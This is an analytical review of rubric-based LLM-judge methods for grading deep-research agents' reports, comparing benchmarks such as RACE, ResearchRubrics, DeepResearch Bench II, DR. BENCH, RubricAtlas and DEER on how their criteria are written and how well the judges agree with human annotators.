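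The main objection is that a model can only write criteria for what it can already identify as important. RACE's judge writes its criteria from the assignment alone, before anyone has researched the subject. Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), which describes a deep research agent, points out that nobody can fully specify the evidence a report needs before the investigation begins. Suppose the most important fact about a market is a regulation that came into force last month. The judge may leave it out of the criteria, an agent built on a similar model may not search for it, and the report will lose no points for omitting it.

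### How RACE grades a report

RACE's four fixed dimensions are comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. Du and colleagues set them by hand because they found that criteria a model writes from scratch can stray far from the assessment's purpose.

The judge then reads the task and divides a total weight of 1 among the four dimensions. It does this several times, and RACE averages the weights. The prompt includes examples of how to reason about weights. In one, a study of whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, insight gets 0.35, comprehensiveness 0.30, instruction-following 0.20 and readability 0.15.

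Next, the judge writes criteria for each dimension. Each criterion has a weight and a short explanation of why it matters for this task. The weights within a dimension also add up to 1.

Before grading, a language model removes the citations from the report, because long or complicated ones can interfere with the judging. A separate procedure, FACT, checks the citations. The judge then receives the report, a reference report on the same task and the full list of criteria. For each criterion, it writes a comparison of the two reports and scores each from 0 to 10. The reference reports came from Google's Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research in April 2025.

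Suppose the judge wrote four comprehensiveness criteria for the charging-station task: demand (weight 0.4), costs and revenue (0.3), regulation (0.2) and competitors (0.1). A new report gets marks of 8, 7, 5 and 7 on them, so its comprehensiveness score is 0.4 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 7 = 7.0. The table gives invented scores for all four dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | New report | Reference report |
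|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Weighted total | 1.00 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The final score is

target / (target + reference) = 7.2 / (7.2 + 8.0) = 0.474,

which the benchmark would publish as 47.4. A report exactly as good as the reference gets 50.

This formula makes gaps look smaller than they are. A report that scores 45 has earned 45/55, or 82%, of the reference's marks, although Du and colleagues liken scores of 45 and 50 to human marks of 90 and 100. In their results, OpenAI's agent scored 46.98 and Grok's scored 40.24, which means the agents earned roughly 89% and 67% of the reference's marks.

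The judge also marks the reference again for each report, so the reference's marks can vary. If it got 8.0 beside one report and 7.5 beside another, two reports that each got 7.2 would score 47.4 and 49.0. Marking the reference again can help, because a judge that is unusually strict on one run will probably be strict with both texts. But the final score then contains noise from both sets of marks.

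### Agreement with the annotators

Du and colleagues compared RACE's scores with their annotators' grades on the benchmark's 50 Chinese tasks, but not on its 50 English tasks. Three annotators graded the four agents' reports on each task, which took each annotator about an hour and a half, and nobody worked on more than three tasks. They graded the four dimensions and overall quality. They had only basic guidance, so their overall grades reflect their own idea of a good report more than the researchers' idea.

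The table compares several ways of using the judge. With the plain prompt, the judge gives one overall score from 0 to 10, without criteria or a reference. The last column shows the Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the annotators' average scores, computed across the four reports on each task and then averaged over tasks.

| Method | Pairwise agreement | Correlation within a task |
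|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 58.89% | 0.40 |
| RACE without the reference | 66.56% | 0.58 |
| RACE with static criteria | 68.33% | 0.58 |
| RACE with the two reports in reverse order | 69.56% | 0.57 |
| RACE without weights | 71.11% | 0.59 |
| Full RACE | 71.33% | 0.60 |
| Two annotators | 68.44% | not reported |

Du and colleagues calculated the correlations on only 37 of the 50 tasks. They excluded the other 13 because the intraclass correlation between the annotators was negative, so the grades showed no sign of agreement about which reports were better. The exclusion is reasonable, but it leaves out about a quarter of the tasks, on which the annotators apparently had no consensus for a judge to match.

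RACE's correlation over system averages, at 0.995, was barely above the plain prompt's 0.989, so it is no evidence for the criteria.

The pairwise agreement is more informative, although it is unclear how the researchers counted it. According to their appendix, each of the 300 pairs of reports has a single human preference, based on the average of the three annotators' overall scores. But the published percentages don't fit 300 comparisons. For example, 58.89% of 300 is 176.67, while 58.89% of 900 is 530. Every pairwise figure in the paper corresponds to a whole number out of 900. The researchers may have compared the judge with each annotator separately or averaged three runs of the judge.

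The claim that RACE agrees with people more than people agree with each other means something different under each possibility. Suppose every pair has a right answer and the annotators err independently and equally often. Two annotators who agree 68.44% of the time would then each be right about 80% of the time. If RACE matched individual annotators 71.33% of the time, it would be right about 85% of the time, more often than one annotator. If it instead matched the average of three annotators 71.33% of the time, it would be right only about 77% of the time, slightly less often than one annotator, because the average is more reliable. These assumptions are crude, since some pairs are harder than others and some may have no right answer. Still, we can't tell from the published figures whether RACE is better or worse than a single expert.

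### How much the tailoring adds

Full RACE, which tailors its criteria to each task, beat the plain prompt by 12.4 percentage points. With static criteria (the same list for every task), the margin was 9.4 points, so about three quarters of the gain doesn't depend on tailoring the criteria. Neither does nearly nine tenths of the gain in correlation within a task.

The remaining 3 points equal nine pairs out of 300. That difference would be significant on a standard paired test only if one version was right and the other wrong on about 21 pairs or fewer, and Du and colleagues don't report how many such pairs there were. Changing the judge model had a similar effect. With full RACE, OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on 68.11% of pairs, about as often as Gemini did with static criteria.

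The study can't fully separate the effect of the criteria from that of the reference report, because two of the six combinations are missing.

| Criteria | Report graded alone | Report graded beside the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.89% | not tested |
| Static | not tested | 68.33% |
| Tailored | 66.56% | 71.33% |

The bottom row shows that the reference adds 4.8 points when the criteria are tailored. When the judge grades reports alone, tailored criteria add 7.7 points over a plain prompt, but static criteria might have added nearly as much. A plain prompt with the reference might also have done well, since comparing two reports is a different task from grading one. Neither was tested, but Du and colleagues have released their annotators' grades, so anyone could run both tests.

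The static list was also a weak baseline. Its criteria include "Information Coverage Breadth" and "Analysis Depth and Originality", which add little to the names of the dimensions. The paper doesn't identify who wrote the list. The criteria it prints each have a weight of 0.25, so there are presumably four per dimension. The tailored lists may well be longer, because the example in the prompt breaks off after four comprehensiveness criteria whose weights add up to only 0.60. Some of the 3 points could therefore come from having more criteria instead of more suitable ones. The experiment shows that tailored criteria do slightly better than a short generic list, but it didn't compare them with a detailed human standard, such as the 39 criteria from Wikipedia.

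The weights hardly matter, since removing both the dimension weights and the criterion weights reduced performance by only 0.2 points, less than one pair in 300. In the worked example above, equal weights for the four dimensions would change the final score from 47.4 to 47.9. Weights make a large difference only when each report is better in some respects, and the ranking of the four agents barely changed across dimensions. Gemini's agent came first, OpenAI's second, Perplexity's third and Grok's fourth on comprehensiveness, insight and readability. On instruction-following, OpenAI's agent led Gemini's by 0.09 points. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the dimensions are somewhat independent, but so small a difference is weak evidence for that. Asking the judge for several sets of weights and averaging them seems unnecessary on these tasks.

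### WritingBench's larger gain

The evidence for tailoring looks much stronger in *WritingBench*. The benchmark has 1,239 writing requests in 100 categories, and many of them specify a style, format or length. A language model writes five criteria for each request. It has more freedom than RACE's judge because no dimensions are fixed in advance, though its prompt mentions relevance, coherence, depth, specificity and adherence to the request. Each criterion includes descriptions of what would earn 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10 points. The judge scores the text on one criterion at a time, without a reference text, and the final score is the unweighted average of the five scores.

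Wu and colleagues compared these criteria with two static lists that domain experts had designed. One list was the same for every request, and the other had a version for each domain, such as law or education. Five annotators with a background in linguistics saw two responses to each of 300 requests and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the annotators.

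| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Static, same for all requests | 69% | 65% |
| Static, one list per domain | 40% | 59% |
| Written by the model for each request | 79% | 87% |

Tailoring adds 10 points with one judge and 22 with the other, compared with 3 in RACE, probably in part because writing requests contain more explicit instructions. If a user wants a speech in a retired teacher's voice, a criterion about that voice is useful, and a general list won't have one. RACE's static criteria, by contrast, include a dimension for following instructions, and the judge receives the task. The annotators in *WritingBench* also had to choose according to the requirements of the request, which is what tailored criteria measure. Readers who chose the text they liked better might have agreed with the tailored criteria less often.

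The middle row of the table is a reason for caution, because the experts' domain lists did much worse than the universal list even though they should fit the requests at least as well. With ChatGPT, they did worse than a coin toss would on pairs where the annotators had a preference. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the requests, but diversity should hurt the universal list even more. Ties may also be a cause, since if vague criteria led the judge to give both responses the same average score, that would count as a disagreement whenever the annotators preferred one of them. The paper prints the prompts for the tailored criteria but not the experts' lists, so readers can't check the quality of those lists. It also doesn't report how often the annotators agreed with each other.

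The result suggests that criteria written by experts are not always useful. It is weaker evidence that models write better criteria than experts, because the experts had to write for a whole domain while the model could read each request. A fair comparison would have both write criteria for the same request.

A well-chosen criterion can still be hard to apply. One request asked for an advertising slogan of 10 to 15 words for a pet-grooming salon. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote "Pamper Your Pet, Delight Your Heart", which has six. A tailored criterion can state the limit, but the judge has to count the words, which a few lines of code would do more reliably. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less precise on complicated length requirements and recommend combining it with fixed rules.

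Applying the criteria doesn't require a large model. Wu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 50,000 examples of grading by language models. It agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, a rate between those of the two larger judges. They then used it to pick the better half of 24,000 writing samples for training other models. The models trained on that half scored 8.49 on *WritingBench*, against 8.45 and 8.46 for models trained on all the samples. On another benchmark, the differences were 0.01 and zero. Wu and colleagues treat these results as further evidence for the criteria. Matching the full set with half the data is useful, but without a comparison to a random half, it is weak evidence that the model selected well. Later papers still use *WritingBench* as a test set, including *From Coarse to Fine* (2026).

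### New judges for RACE in 2026

*DeepResearch Bench II* (January 2026), by largely the same team that designed RACE, criticises benchmarks whose criteria are "directly defined by LLMs", because the resulting scores can be biased relative to human experts and are hard to verify. It takes its own criteria from expert-written reports.

On 11 May 2026, Du and colleagues made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the official judge for RACE because Google was about to retire Gemini-2.5-pro. They first compared three candidate judges' grades with the annotators' grades of the original 200 reports. All three exceeded the human agreement level, now given as 68.78%, by 1.3 to 3 points, and GPT-5.5 had the highest pairwise agreement. Its figure must therefore be close to 72%, only about half a point above Gemini's in 2025.

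A much newer model thus brought almost no improvement. Disagreement among the annotators limits what any judge can achieve, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, since a perfect judge would match individual annotators about 80% of the time under the crude assumptions used earlier. The remaining gap could come from criteria that omit things the annotators cared about, and a better judge would not fix that.

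Gemini-2.5-pro wrote the criteria and did the grading for the original results, and the product that came first was also based on it and had supplied the reference reports. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the four original agents kept the same order and each scored about one point higher, according to the official leaderboard from September 2026, which Meituan reproduce. Gemini's agent got 49.98, almost exactly the 50 expected of a system compared with its own earlier reports. So bias in the grading can't explain much of Gemini's lead. Bias in the criteria is still possible, because Meituan describe running the GPT-5.5 version with the official criteria and weights unchanged, and Gemini may have written those.

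The reference reports still date from April 2025, and many agents now outscore them. Ten of the fourteen systems on that leaderboard scored above 50, and the best scored 55.99. As scores rise above 50, further improvements add less to them. If the reference stays at 7, improving from 7 to 8 adds 3.3 points to the final score, and improving from 9 to 10 adds only 2.6. No system in the human study beat the reference on average, so the study provides little evidence about whether readers would notice the differences between the current leaders. For instance, Meituan's agent scored 55.25 and ChatGPT's scored 54.95, and Meituan cautions that its comparisons don't establish statistical significance.

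In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded their agent's reports with Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview instead of the official judge, and the agent scored 46.1. They list this score beside 46.9 for OpenAI's agent, which they took from an earlier paper and which is within 0.1 points of the original 2025 result. The two scores therefore seem to come from different judges. Switching the judge from Gemini-2.5-pro to GPT-5.5 changed every original agent's score by about a point, so the difference in judges could explain the entire 0.8-point gap.

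## Criteria that experts write for each task

Some researchers want people to write the criteria, as they did for Wikipedia, but to tailor them to each task, as a model can. They argue that what matters in a report depends on its subject, and that the person requesting it leaves much of this unsaid. For example, Sharma and colleagues say that a good explanation of a medical treatment also covers side effects or costs, because a well-informed reader would expect them.

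The argument for criteria written by experts is stronger for requirements that come from experience, since a language model would probably think of side effects too. *DR. BENCH* (2025), a benchmark also called RigorousBench, includes a task about adopting a stray cat, and one criterion for that task rewards advice to secure the windows of a high-rise flat so that the cat can't fall out.

Asking people to check a model's list of criteria may not be enough, because someone who starts from a draft tends to correct its details and may never consider what it leaves out. Sharma and colleagues call this anchoring bias, and to avoid it they did not let a model suggest any of their criteria.

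### How ResearchRubrics works

ResearchRubrics (November 2025) has 101 prompts on subjects from business planning to history. Each prompt has 20 to 43 criteria, for a total of 2,593. One person drafts a prompt and its criteria, a second reviews the draft and works on it with the first, and a third makes an independent final check. Sharma and colleagues call all three "experts", meaning people with a strong background in science or engineering who are skilled at designing tasks. They are not necessarily specialists in the subject, although they chose only subjects they were familiar with.

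Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks a mandatory requirement, and lower positive weights mark desirable extras. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and a report satisfies one by committing the fault. The judge awards 1 if the report satisfies a criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. As in *Autorubric*, the score is the weighted sum of these verdicts divided by the sum of the positive weights.

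Suppose a user asks for a comparison of surgery and physiotherapy for a knee injury. The criteria and verdicts below are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points, three levels | Points, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares recovery after each treatment | 5 | Satisfied | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends one and gives reasons | 4 | Partly | 2 | 0 |
| Mentions costs, which the user didn't ask about | 3 | Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |
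| Cites clinical trials | 2 | Satisfied | 2 | 2 |
| States that the surgery has no risks | −4 | Satisfied | −4 | −4 |

The positive weights add up to 14, so the report scores 5/14, or 0.36. Without the false statement about risk, it would score 9/14, or 0.64. Two-level grading treats "partly" as "not satisfied", which lowers the score to 3/14, or 0.21. It is more lenient about faults, because a fault that is only partly present loses the report no points, although Sharma and colleagues describe this grading as strict.

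On Sharma and colleagues' scale, a fault weighted at −4 is "critically detrimental", yet this report still earns about a third of the available points because its strengths offset the fault. A reader who cares about minimum standards should look at the mandatory criteria separately, as they do when they break down failures.

In their tests, Gemini's agent scored 67.7% under three-level grading, OpenAI's 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Two-level grading lowered these scores by 6 to 8 points without changing the order. By September 2026, Meituan had reported 79.83% for its own agent. Sharma and colleagues found that unstated requirements and weak synthesis of sources accounted for nearly half of all failures. However, criteria on unstated requirements are among the most common in the benchmark, so they would account for many failures even if agents met them as often as other criteria.

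### Agreement with nine annotators

Nine annotators graded the 303 reports that the three agents wrote, and the researchers compared the annotators' verdicts with those of three LLM judges. They measured agreement with *macro F1*. For each kind of verdict, F1 combines the share of the judge's verdicts that match the annotators' with the share of the annotators' verdicts that the judge matches. Macro F1 is the average of these scores, with every kind of verdict counted equally. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 with two levels of verdict and from 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

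Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity, and Zhu and colleagues later used two levels when they tested their agent on this benchmark. Agreement is still lower with three levels after we correct for guessing, which scores about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three if the verdicts are equally common. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1, the best results are 0.52 with two levels and 0.35 with three. However, macro F1 treats a confusion between "partly" and "satisfied" as a complete miss, although it changes the report's score by only half the criterion's weight. Three-level grading could therefore produce total scores that are as accurate as those from two-level grading.

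The annotators decided only whether reports met the criteria, not whether these were the right criteria or which report they preferred. Their agreement with the judge therefore can't be compared with the 71% that Du and colleagues found for RACE, and it doesn't test the central claim that experts' criteria capture what readers want.

Sharma and colleagues also varied the wording of their criteria, many of which include a few acceptable answers in brackets. When a model deleted these answers, agreement fell by 1 to 4 points. It fell by 15 to 22 points when a model expanded each criterion into a single sentence of about 100 words, with definitions, examples and any information that seemed to be missing. With two levels, agreement on these longer criteria was 0.51 to 0.56, not much better than guessing.

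They conclude that automated expansion cannot replace expert curation. That is right for this kind of expansion, but the annotators presumably graded against the original criteria, and a report that meets a short criterion can easily fail a version with several added conditions. A model that wrote short criteria from scratch might do much better, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Criteria that state the answer

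*DeepResearch Bench II* agrees that criteria should come from experts but considers those in ResearchRubrics too coarse. Suppose a criterion requires a report to explain why small cities lose workers. A judge that can't identify the real reasons may accept any plausible explanation, including an invented one. In *DeepResearch Bench II* the criterion names the reason, a mismatch in the structure of jobs, so the judge only has to look for it in the report. The bracketed examples in ResearchRubrics also give the judge some correct answers, but they aren't exhaustive.

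The researchers collected 132 open-access articles, including journal reviews and government reports, that experts had typically spent weeks or months writing. A language model turned each article into a research task and a list of criteria, then graded the article against the list. If the article met fewer than 90% of the criteria for either information or analysis, the model started again. Annotators then removed redundant or illogical criteria and clarified vague ones. Finally, specialists in each field spent more than 400 hours checking that the criteria were faithful to the article, mattered to the task and relied only on public information.

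This process produced 9,430 yes-or-no criteria, about 71 per task, and a report's score is the share of them it meets. OpenAI's agent scored highest in the original tests, at 45.4%. Seven of the eight agents scored above 79% on presentation, but none met more than 40% of the criteria on finding information. In September 2026, Meituan's agent reached 51.35%, graded by a newer judge.

Stating the answer does seem to make grading easier. On ten reports that people had also graded, Gemini-2.5-pro matched 91.75% of the human verdicts. Agents fail somewhat more than half of the criteria, so a judge that always answered "no" would probably match 50% to 60%. Gemini's accuracy stayed between 90.4% and 92.3% whether it graded five criteria at a time or the whole list. The judge's general impression of a report therefore seems to have less influence when it is looking for a specific fact, whereas that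 influence is a possible problem in Wiki Live Challenge. Ten reports are a small sample, however.

Any agent that finds the source article also finds the answers. The researchers instruct agents not to open the article and give no credit for a correct answer if the report cites it. They acknowledge that instructions can't fully prevent access, and recommend that developers block the articles in their search tools.

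### How human an extracted list is

Every criterion in *DeepResearch Bench II* comes from something the articles' authors wrote, but they weren't writing a grading guide. A model chose which of their statements to use and worded the criteria, and people then edited its list. Mercor, a company that publishes a leaderboard for the benchmark, calls the criteria "expert-written", which is therefore only partly true.

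Nobody assigned weights to the criteria, so a topic's weight depends on how many criteria it has. The researchers' rules require a separate criterion for every numerical value, so a table of ten figures could count ten times as much as the article's main conclusion.

In *ResearchRubrics*, people made all of these decisions, but they didn't have to be specialists. The criteria in *DeepResearch Bench II* were extracted from articles written by specialists, and specialists also reviewed them. If knowledge of the subject matters more than who wrote the criteria, the extracted criteria could be better.

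Anchoring is still a concern. The 400 hours of review averaged about two and a half minutes for each of the 9,430 criteria. A specialist can reject a wrong figure in that time, but noticing what is missing from a list of 71 criteria takes longer. The reviewers did look for omissions, but in describing the review, the researchers don't say how many criteria the reviewers added.

### Sharing criteria among tasks

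Another way to reduce the work is to write some criteria once and use them repeatedly. *DR. BENCH* has 214 tasks and a list of 48 general criteria, worth 73 points, that applies to all of them. The list covers structure, clarity, depth, citations, originality, use of data and formatting. For each task, experts add at least eight specific criteria, worth 30 points in total. The two parts count equally:

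quality = ½ × (specific points / 30) + ½ × (general points / 73).

A report with 18 specific points and 60 general points scores ½ × 0.600 + ½ × 0.822, or 0.711.

The general half of the criteria suits some tasks badly. In the cat task, the user has just seen a stray cat by the roadside and wants to know how to adopt it, but the general criteria reward a "formal, academic, and objective tone", a critique of existing viewpoints and suggestions for future research. The specific criteria, which cover deworming, microchips and the best material for a food bowl, are much more useful. Han and colleagues also combine general and specific material in DEER, where the judge applies a fixed list using expert guidance on each task.

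*DR. BENCH* reports 99.3% agreement between people and the judge, measured on about 35% of the judge's scores. This is far higher than other benchmarks report, probably because people were checking scores the judge had already given, which is an easier test than grading independently.

RubricAtlas (October 2026) shares criteria only among tasks of the same type. Wang and colleagues sorted Chinese financial reports from 64 institutions into 99 types, with a median of 30 reports each, and listed the recurring questions for each type. One type covers the operations and value of oil and gas producers, and 14 of its 21 reports discuss which advantages a company has over its rivals and whether those advantages will last. An agent's report on such a producer therefore has to name advantages that a reader can check, compare them with those of named competitors, and explain what could preserve or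 erode them. Nine yes-or-no checks cover these three requirements.

The whole collection has 921 questions and 8,160 checks. Sharing criteria within a type avoids demanding an academic tone from a pet owner, but it works only where professionals have published many similar reports, which they probably haven't done for stray cats.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on a report's content. When they deleted the passages that answered a particular question, the average score on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21. Adding irrelevant or duplicated text did not detectably raise scores. But these scores measure only completeness, and a report can include the required comparison and still get it wrong. When two LLM judges separately looked for ten kinds of flaw in facts and reasoning, their median kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.16, compared with 0.71 for the completeness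 checks.

There is little evidence yet that readers prefer the reports that score higher. The first author, a finance student who helped design the framework, compared 20 pairs of reports and found the two reports equally good in seven pairs. The scores matched the author's preference in eight of the other 13 pairs, which could easily happen by chance.

### What the hours pay for

The table compares the human work behind these lists. It also includes DRBench Pro, the Wikipedia-based benchmark by Huang and colleagues.

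| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Human work on the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics (Sharma and colleagues) | 101 | 2,593, or 26 per task | Over 2,800 hours, including the prompts |
| *DeepResearch Bench II* | 132 | 9,430, or 71 per task | Over 400 hours of expert review, plus earlier editing |
| *DR. BENCH* | 214 | 48 general, plus at least 8 per task | Experts write the specific criteria; three rounds of review |
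| RubricAtlas (Wang and colleagues) | 99, one per type | 8,160, or 82 per type | Authors check items that a model flags |
| DRBench Pro (Huang and colleagues) | 144 | 44,102, or 306 per task | Automatic pipeline |

ResearchRubrics took about 65 minutes of work per criterion, 26 times as long as the expert review for *DeepResearch Bench II*. But *DeepResearch Bench II* relies on the weeks or months experts had already spent on the source articles. Its approach saves time only where someone has published a suitable article under an open licence.

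A benchmark can be reused for every agent that anyone tests, so 2,800 hours of work may be worthwhile, but more work is needed when agents improve and the benchmark needs harder tasks. Training agents takes criteria for many more tasks, so *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) has people choose between reports instead of writing criteria, and trains a model on their preferences to write the criteria. An agent trained with these criteria scored higher on DeepResearch Bench than agents trained with general human criteria or with criteria from GPT-5. However, the comparison did not include expert criteria for each task, and the scores were based on RACE's model-written criteria.

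### One expert's list and another expert's report

When an expert writes or reviews grading criteria, the criteria also reflect that expert's preferences. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), one consultant with over 15 years of experience reviewed the criteria and vetted the prompts and automatic checks, and another consultant might have wanted different ones.

RubricAtlas gives some idea of how much professional reports of the same type differ in what they cover. For the median report type, a single report addressed only 54% of the questions on the full list. Reports differ in length and purpose, so this isn't all a matter of taste. Typical coverage was 73% for reports on individual companies but 33% for retrospective reviews. Three reports together covered 79% of the questions, and ten covered 96%.

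Wang and colleagues then graded the agents using only the questions that appeared in one report, the source of the task. Scores rose by 10.5 points on average. For comparison, they made 200 random selections with the same number of questions and the same mix of common and rare ones. These raised scores by 5.6 points on average, and none raised them by as much as 10.5. So the choice of expert affects scores, but its effect on rankings is less clear. The ranking based on one report had a Kendall's tau of 0.60 with the ranking based on all the questions. The random selections averaged 0.74, but more than one in twenty fell below 0.60, so having fewer questions might explain the change in ranking.

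Another explanation for the higher scores is less favorable to RubricAtlas. Each task came from the topic of one report, so that report's questions may fit the request better. Pooling criteria from many experts reduces the influence of each expert's preferences, but it may also add requirements that the user doesn't need.

A good report can also lose points by covering the subject differently from the expert. *DeepResearch Bench II* reports a substantial gap between agents and human experts. But a source article is bound to do well on criteria taken from it, and the model discarded any list of criteria on which the article did not do well. A second expert writing independently on the same subject would probably choose different facts and examples and could miss many of the criteria. The size of the gap is therefore unknown until someone grades a second expert's report on the same tasks.

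In a *DR. BENCH* task on the history of climate negotiations, a report earns two points for stating that the 2015 conference took place in Le Bourget, but only one for stating the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. It earns another two for stating that the agreement has a stronger incentivizing effect in countries with weaker governance. A well-argued report that reached the opposite conclusion would not earn those two points.

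The final *DR. BENCH* score also depends on keywords. For each task, experts list five expected terms and five that suggest the report has drifted off topic. The off-topic terms for the climate task include "carbon tax". In a task on cooperation during health crises, one criterion rewards comparisons with earlier crises, yet "HIV" is listed as off topic. Each off-topic term can lower the factor for topical focus by up to 0.06. Because this factor averages about 0.5, one term can lower a typical report's score by around 12%. Kimi-K2 had the best quality score of the 13 systems but finished fourth, mainly because it did poorly on this factor.

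Many of these problems are easy to fix. Designers could drop the keywords, give minor details less weight and accept any well-supported conclusion on disputed questions. But accepting more answers makes grading harder. A criterion that states the answer lets a judge who doesn't know the subject catch errors, but it also penalises other correct answers. RubricAtlas avoids this penalty by specifying what to analyse and leaving the conclusion open, but its completeness score can't show whether the conclusion is right. A practical compromise would be to state the answer only for undisputed facts, and to have a second expert attempt the task before the list is finalised. If the second expert's report is good but fails some criteria, those criteria need reconsidering.

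## The case for one overall judgement, and whether splitting it helps

If a good report fails many of an expert's criteria, the criteria may need work, or adding up small verdicts may be a poor way to measure quality. People can usually tell how good a report is without a list, and a language model will grade one in response to a one-sentence prompt. The simplest alternative to a rubric is to ask the model for a single overall grade.

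### What a sum of verdicts can miss

The parts of a text depend on one another. Evidence is worth little if the reader can't tell what it supports, and a long background section is useful only if the conclusion relies on it. A weighted average can't represent this dependence, because a point on one criterion adds the same amount whatever the scores on the others.

Suppose three reports get marks out of 10 for evidence and for structure. The first gets 10 and 2, the second 2 and 10, and the third 6 and 6. A reader might well prefer the third, since the first has good facts but is badly organised, and the second is well organised but has almost no content. Adding the marks can't put the third report ahead of both others, however they are weighted. With equal weights all three tie, and any other weights favour one of the other two. Multiplying the marks would put the third first, because it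 gives 20, 20 and 36, but rubrics usually add them.

Examiners of school and college essays have long defended *holistic scoring* on similar grounds. Each examiner studies sample essays at every grade, then gives a new essay one grade for its overall effect. The method is still used. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests LLM judges on several datasets, including ASAP 2.0, in which each essay has a single grade for overall writing quality.

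The usual objection to a single grade in schools is that it doesn't help a student improve. With an LLM judge, the grade may also depend on something irrelevant, such as length. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between two answers to questions that need a detailed explanation. When it disagreed with people, it chose the longer answer and they chose the shorter one 59% of the time.

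### How DEER arrives at 101 criteria

In DEER, Han and colleagues had the same judges grade the same reports with an overall prompt, with a few headings and with a long list of criteria, which allows a direct comparison. To make the list, a panel of experts started from 80 published standards in 20 fields, including reporting guidelines for clinical trials, the US Federal Rules of Evidence, *The Chicago Manual of Style* and NASA's handbook of systems engineering. The panel extracted the requirements that recur across fields and merged those that overlapped. Ten other experts then voted to pass or fail each requirement, and the final framework includes only those that passed.

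The framework has seven dimensions and 25 subdimensions. Five of the dimensions concern the quality of the report itself.

| Dimension | Subdimensions |
|---|---|
| Request fulfilment | Completeness, scope, helpfulness |
| Analytical soundness | Quantification, reasoning |
| Structural coherence | Introduction, body, conclusion, sections |
| Format and style | Report format, writing quality, paragraph quality, readability |
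| Ethics and compliance | Sensitive topics, safety and impact, balance of perspectives |

The other two dimensions, with nine subdimensions, cover the report's use of sources, and a separate system measures them by checking claims.

For the 16 subdimensions in the table, the panel wrote 46 questions and divided them into 101 criteria. For example, one question is whether the report defines technical terms and uses them consistently, and it has separate criteria for definitions and consistency. Of the criteria, 66 measure whether the required material is there (coverage) and 35 measure how good it is (quality). The judge scores each criterion from 1 to 10 or marks it as not applicable. The prompt describes five bands of scores. For quality, 9 or 10 means fit for a leading international journal, and 3 or 4 means the level of an undergraduate thesis.

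A program then averages these scores in several steps. Within each question, it averages the coverage scores and the quality scores separately, then averages the two results. For example, one question about the introduction has one coverage criterion and three quality criteria. If the coverage score is 8 and the quality scores are 5, 6 and 7, the question gets (8 + 6) / 2 = 7, whereas a plain average of the four scores would be 6.5. The coverage criterion here counts three times as much as each quality criterion.

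The program then averages questions into subdimensions and subdimensions into dimensions. If every dimension counts equally, the introduction accounts for a twentieth of the quality score, because it is one of four subdimensions in one of five dimensions. Quantification accounts for a tenth, because analytical soundness has only two subdimensions.

### Expert guidance for each task

Han and colleagues give the judge expert guidance on each of the 50 tasks, in addition to the 101 fixed criteria. Every task began as a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions by experts in many fields. A subject expert rewrote the question as a request for a report, removed anything that gave away the answer, and listed what an adequate report must contain. A second expert from the same field reviewed the request and the list.

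One task asks when value iteration, an algorithm for planning under uncertainty, converges to the right answer at a geometric rate. The guidance has 12 points, which among other things require the report to prove that each step shrinks the distance between any two candidate solutions by at least a factor of γ, the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The report must also derive the resulting error bound and construct a case where geometric convergence fails, such as γ = 1. Two of the points require it to show that the sign of the rewards doesn't matter, perhaps because the original exam question depended on this.

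The guidance is in effect a second rubric, written for one task. It also takes priority over the first, because under the prompt a report that doesn't meet the guidance relevant to a criterion can't score above 6 on it. So when guidance improves the grading, that is evidence for giving the judge expert knowledge about the task, which is different from splitting quality into smaller pieces.

### What the 45 reports showed

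Han and colleagues compared the methods on 15 tasks from five fields, using three reports written by deep research agents for each task. Two subject experts graded each report's overall quality from 1 to 5, which took about an hour and a half per report. Five language models then graded the same reports under four conditions. The table shows the average results for the five models, and its last column shows how much the models agreed with each other.

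| What the judge received | Pearson correlation with experts | Pairwise agreement with experts | Krippendorff's alpha among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall prompt | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Five dimensions | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| 101 criteria | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| 101 criteria and guidance | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Two experts compared | 0.81 | 0.79 | – |

Splitting quality into 101 criteria barely changed the correlation with the experts, which was 0.64, compared with 0.63 for the overall prompt. The five broad headings did about as well as the long list on both measures. Results improved clearly only with guidance.

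Pairwise agreement rose by 9 points when the judges graded five dimensions, but ties may account for much of that. Han and colleagues counted a pair as agreement only if the judge's and the experts' grades put the two reports in the same order or both tied. Single whole-number grades often tie, while averages over five dimensions seldom do. The experts could also use fractions, which made ties in their grades less likely. If the overall prompt produced ties on 18% of pairs and the experts had none, breaking the judge's ties with a coin toss would raise its agreement from 0.68 to 0.77 without any better understanding of the reports. Asking for an overall grade out of 100 might have a similar effect.

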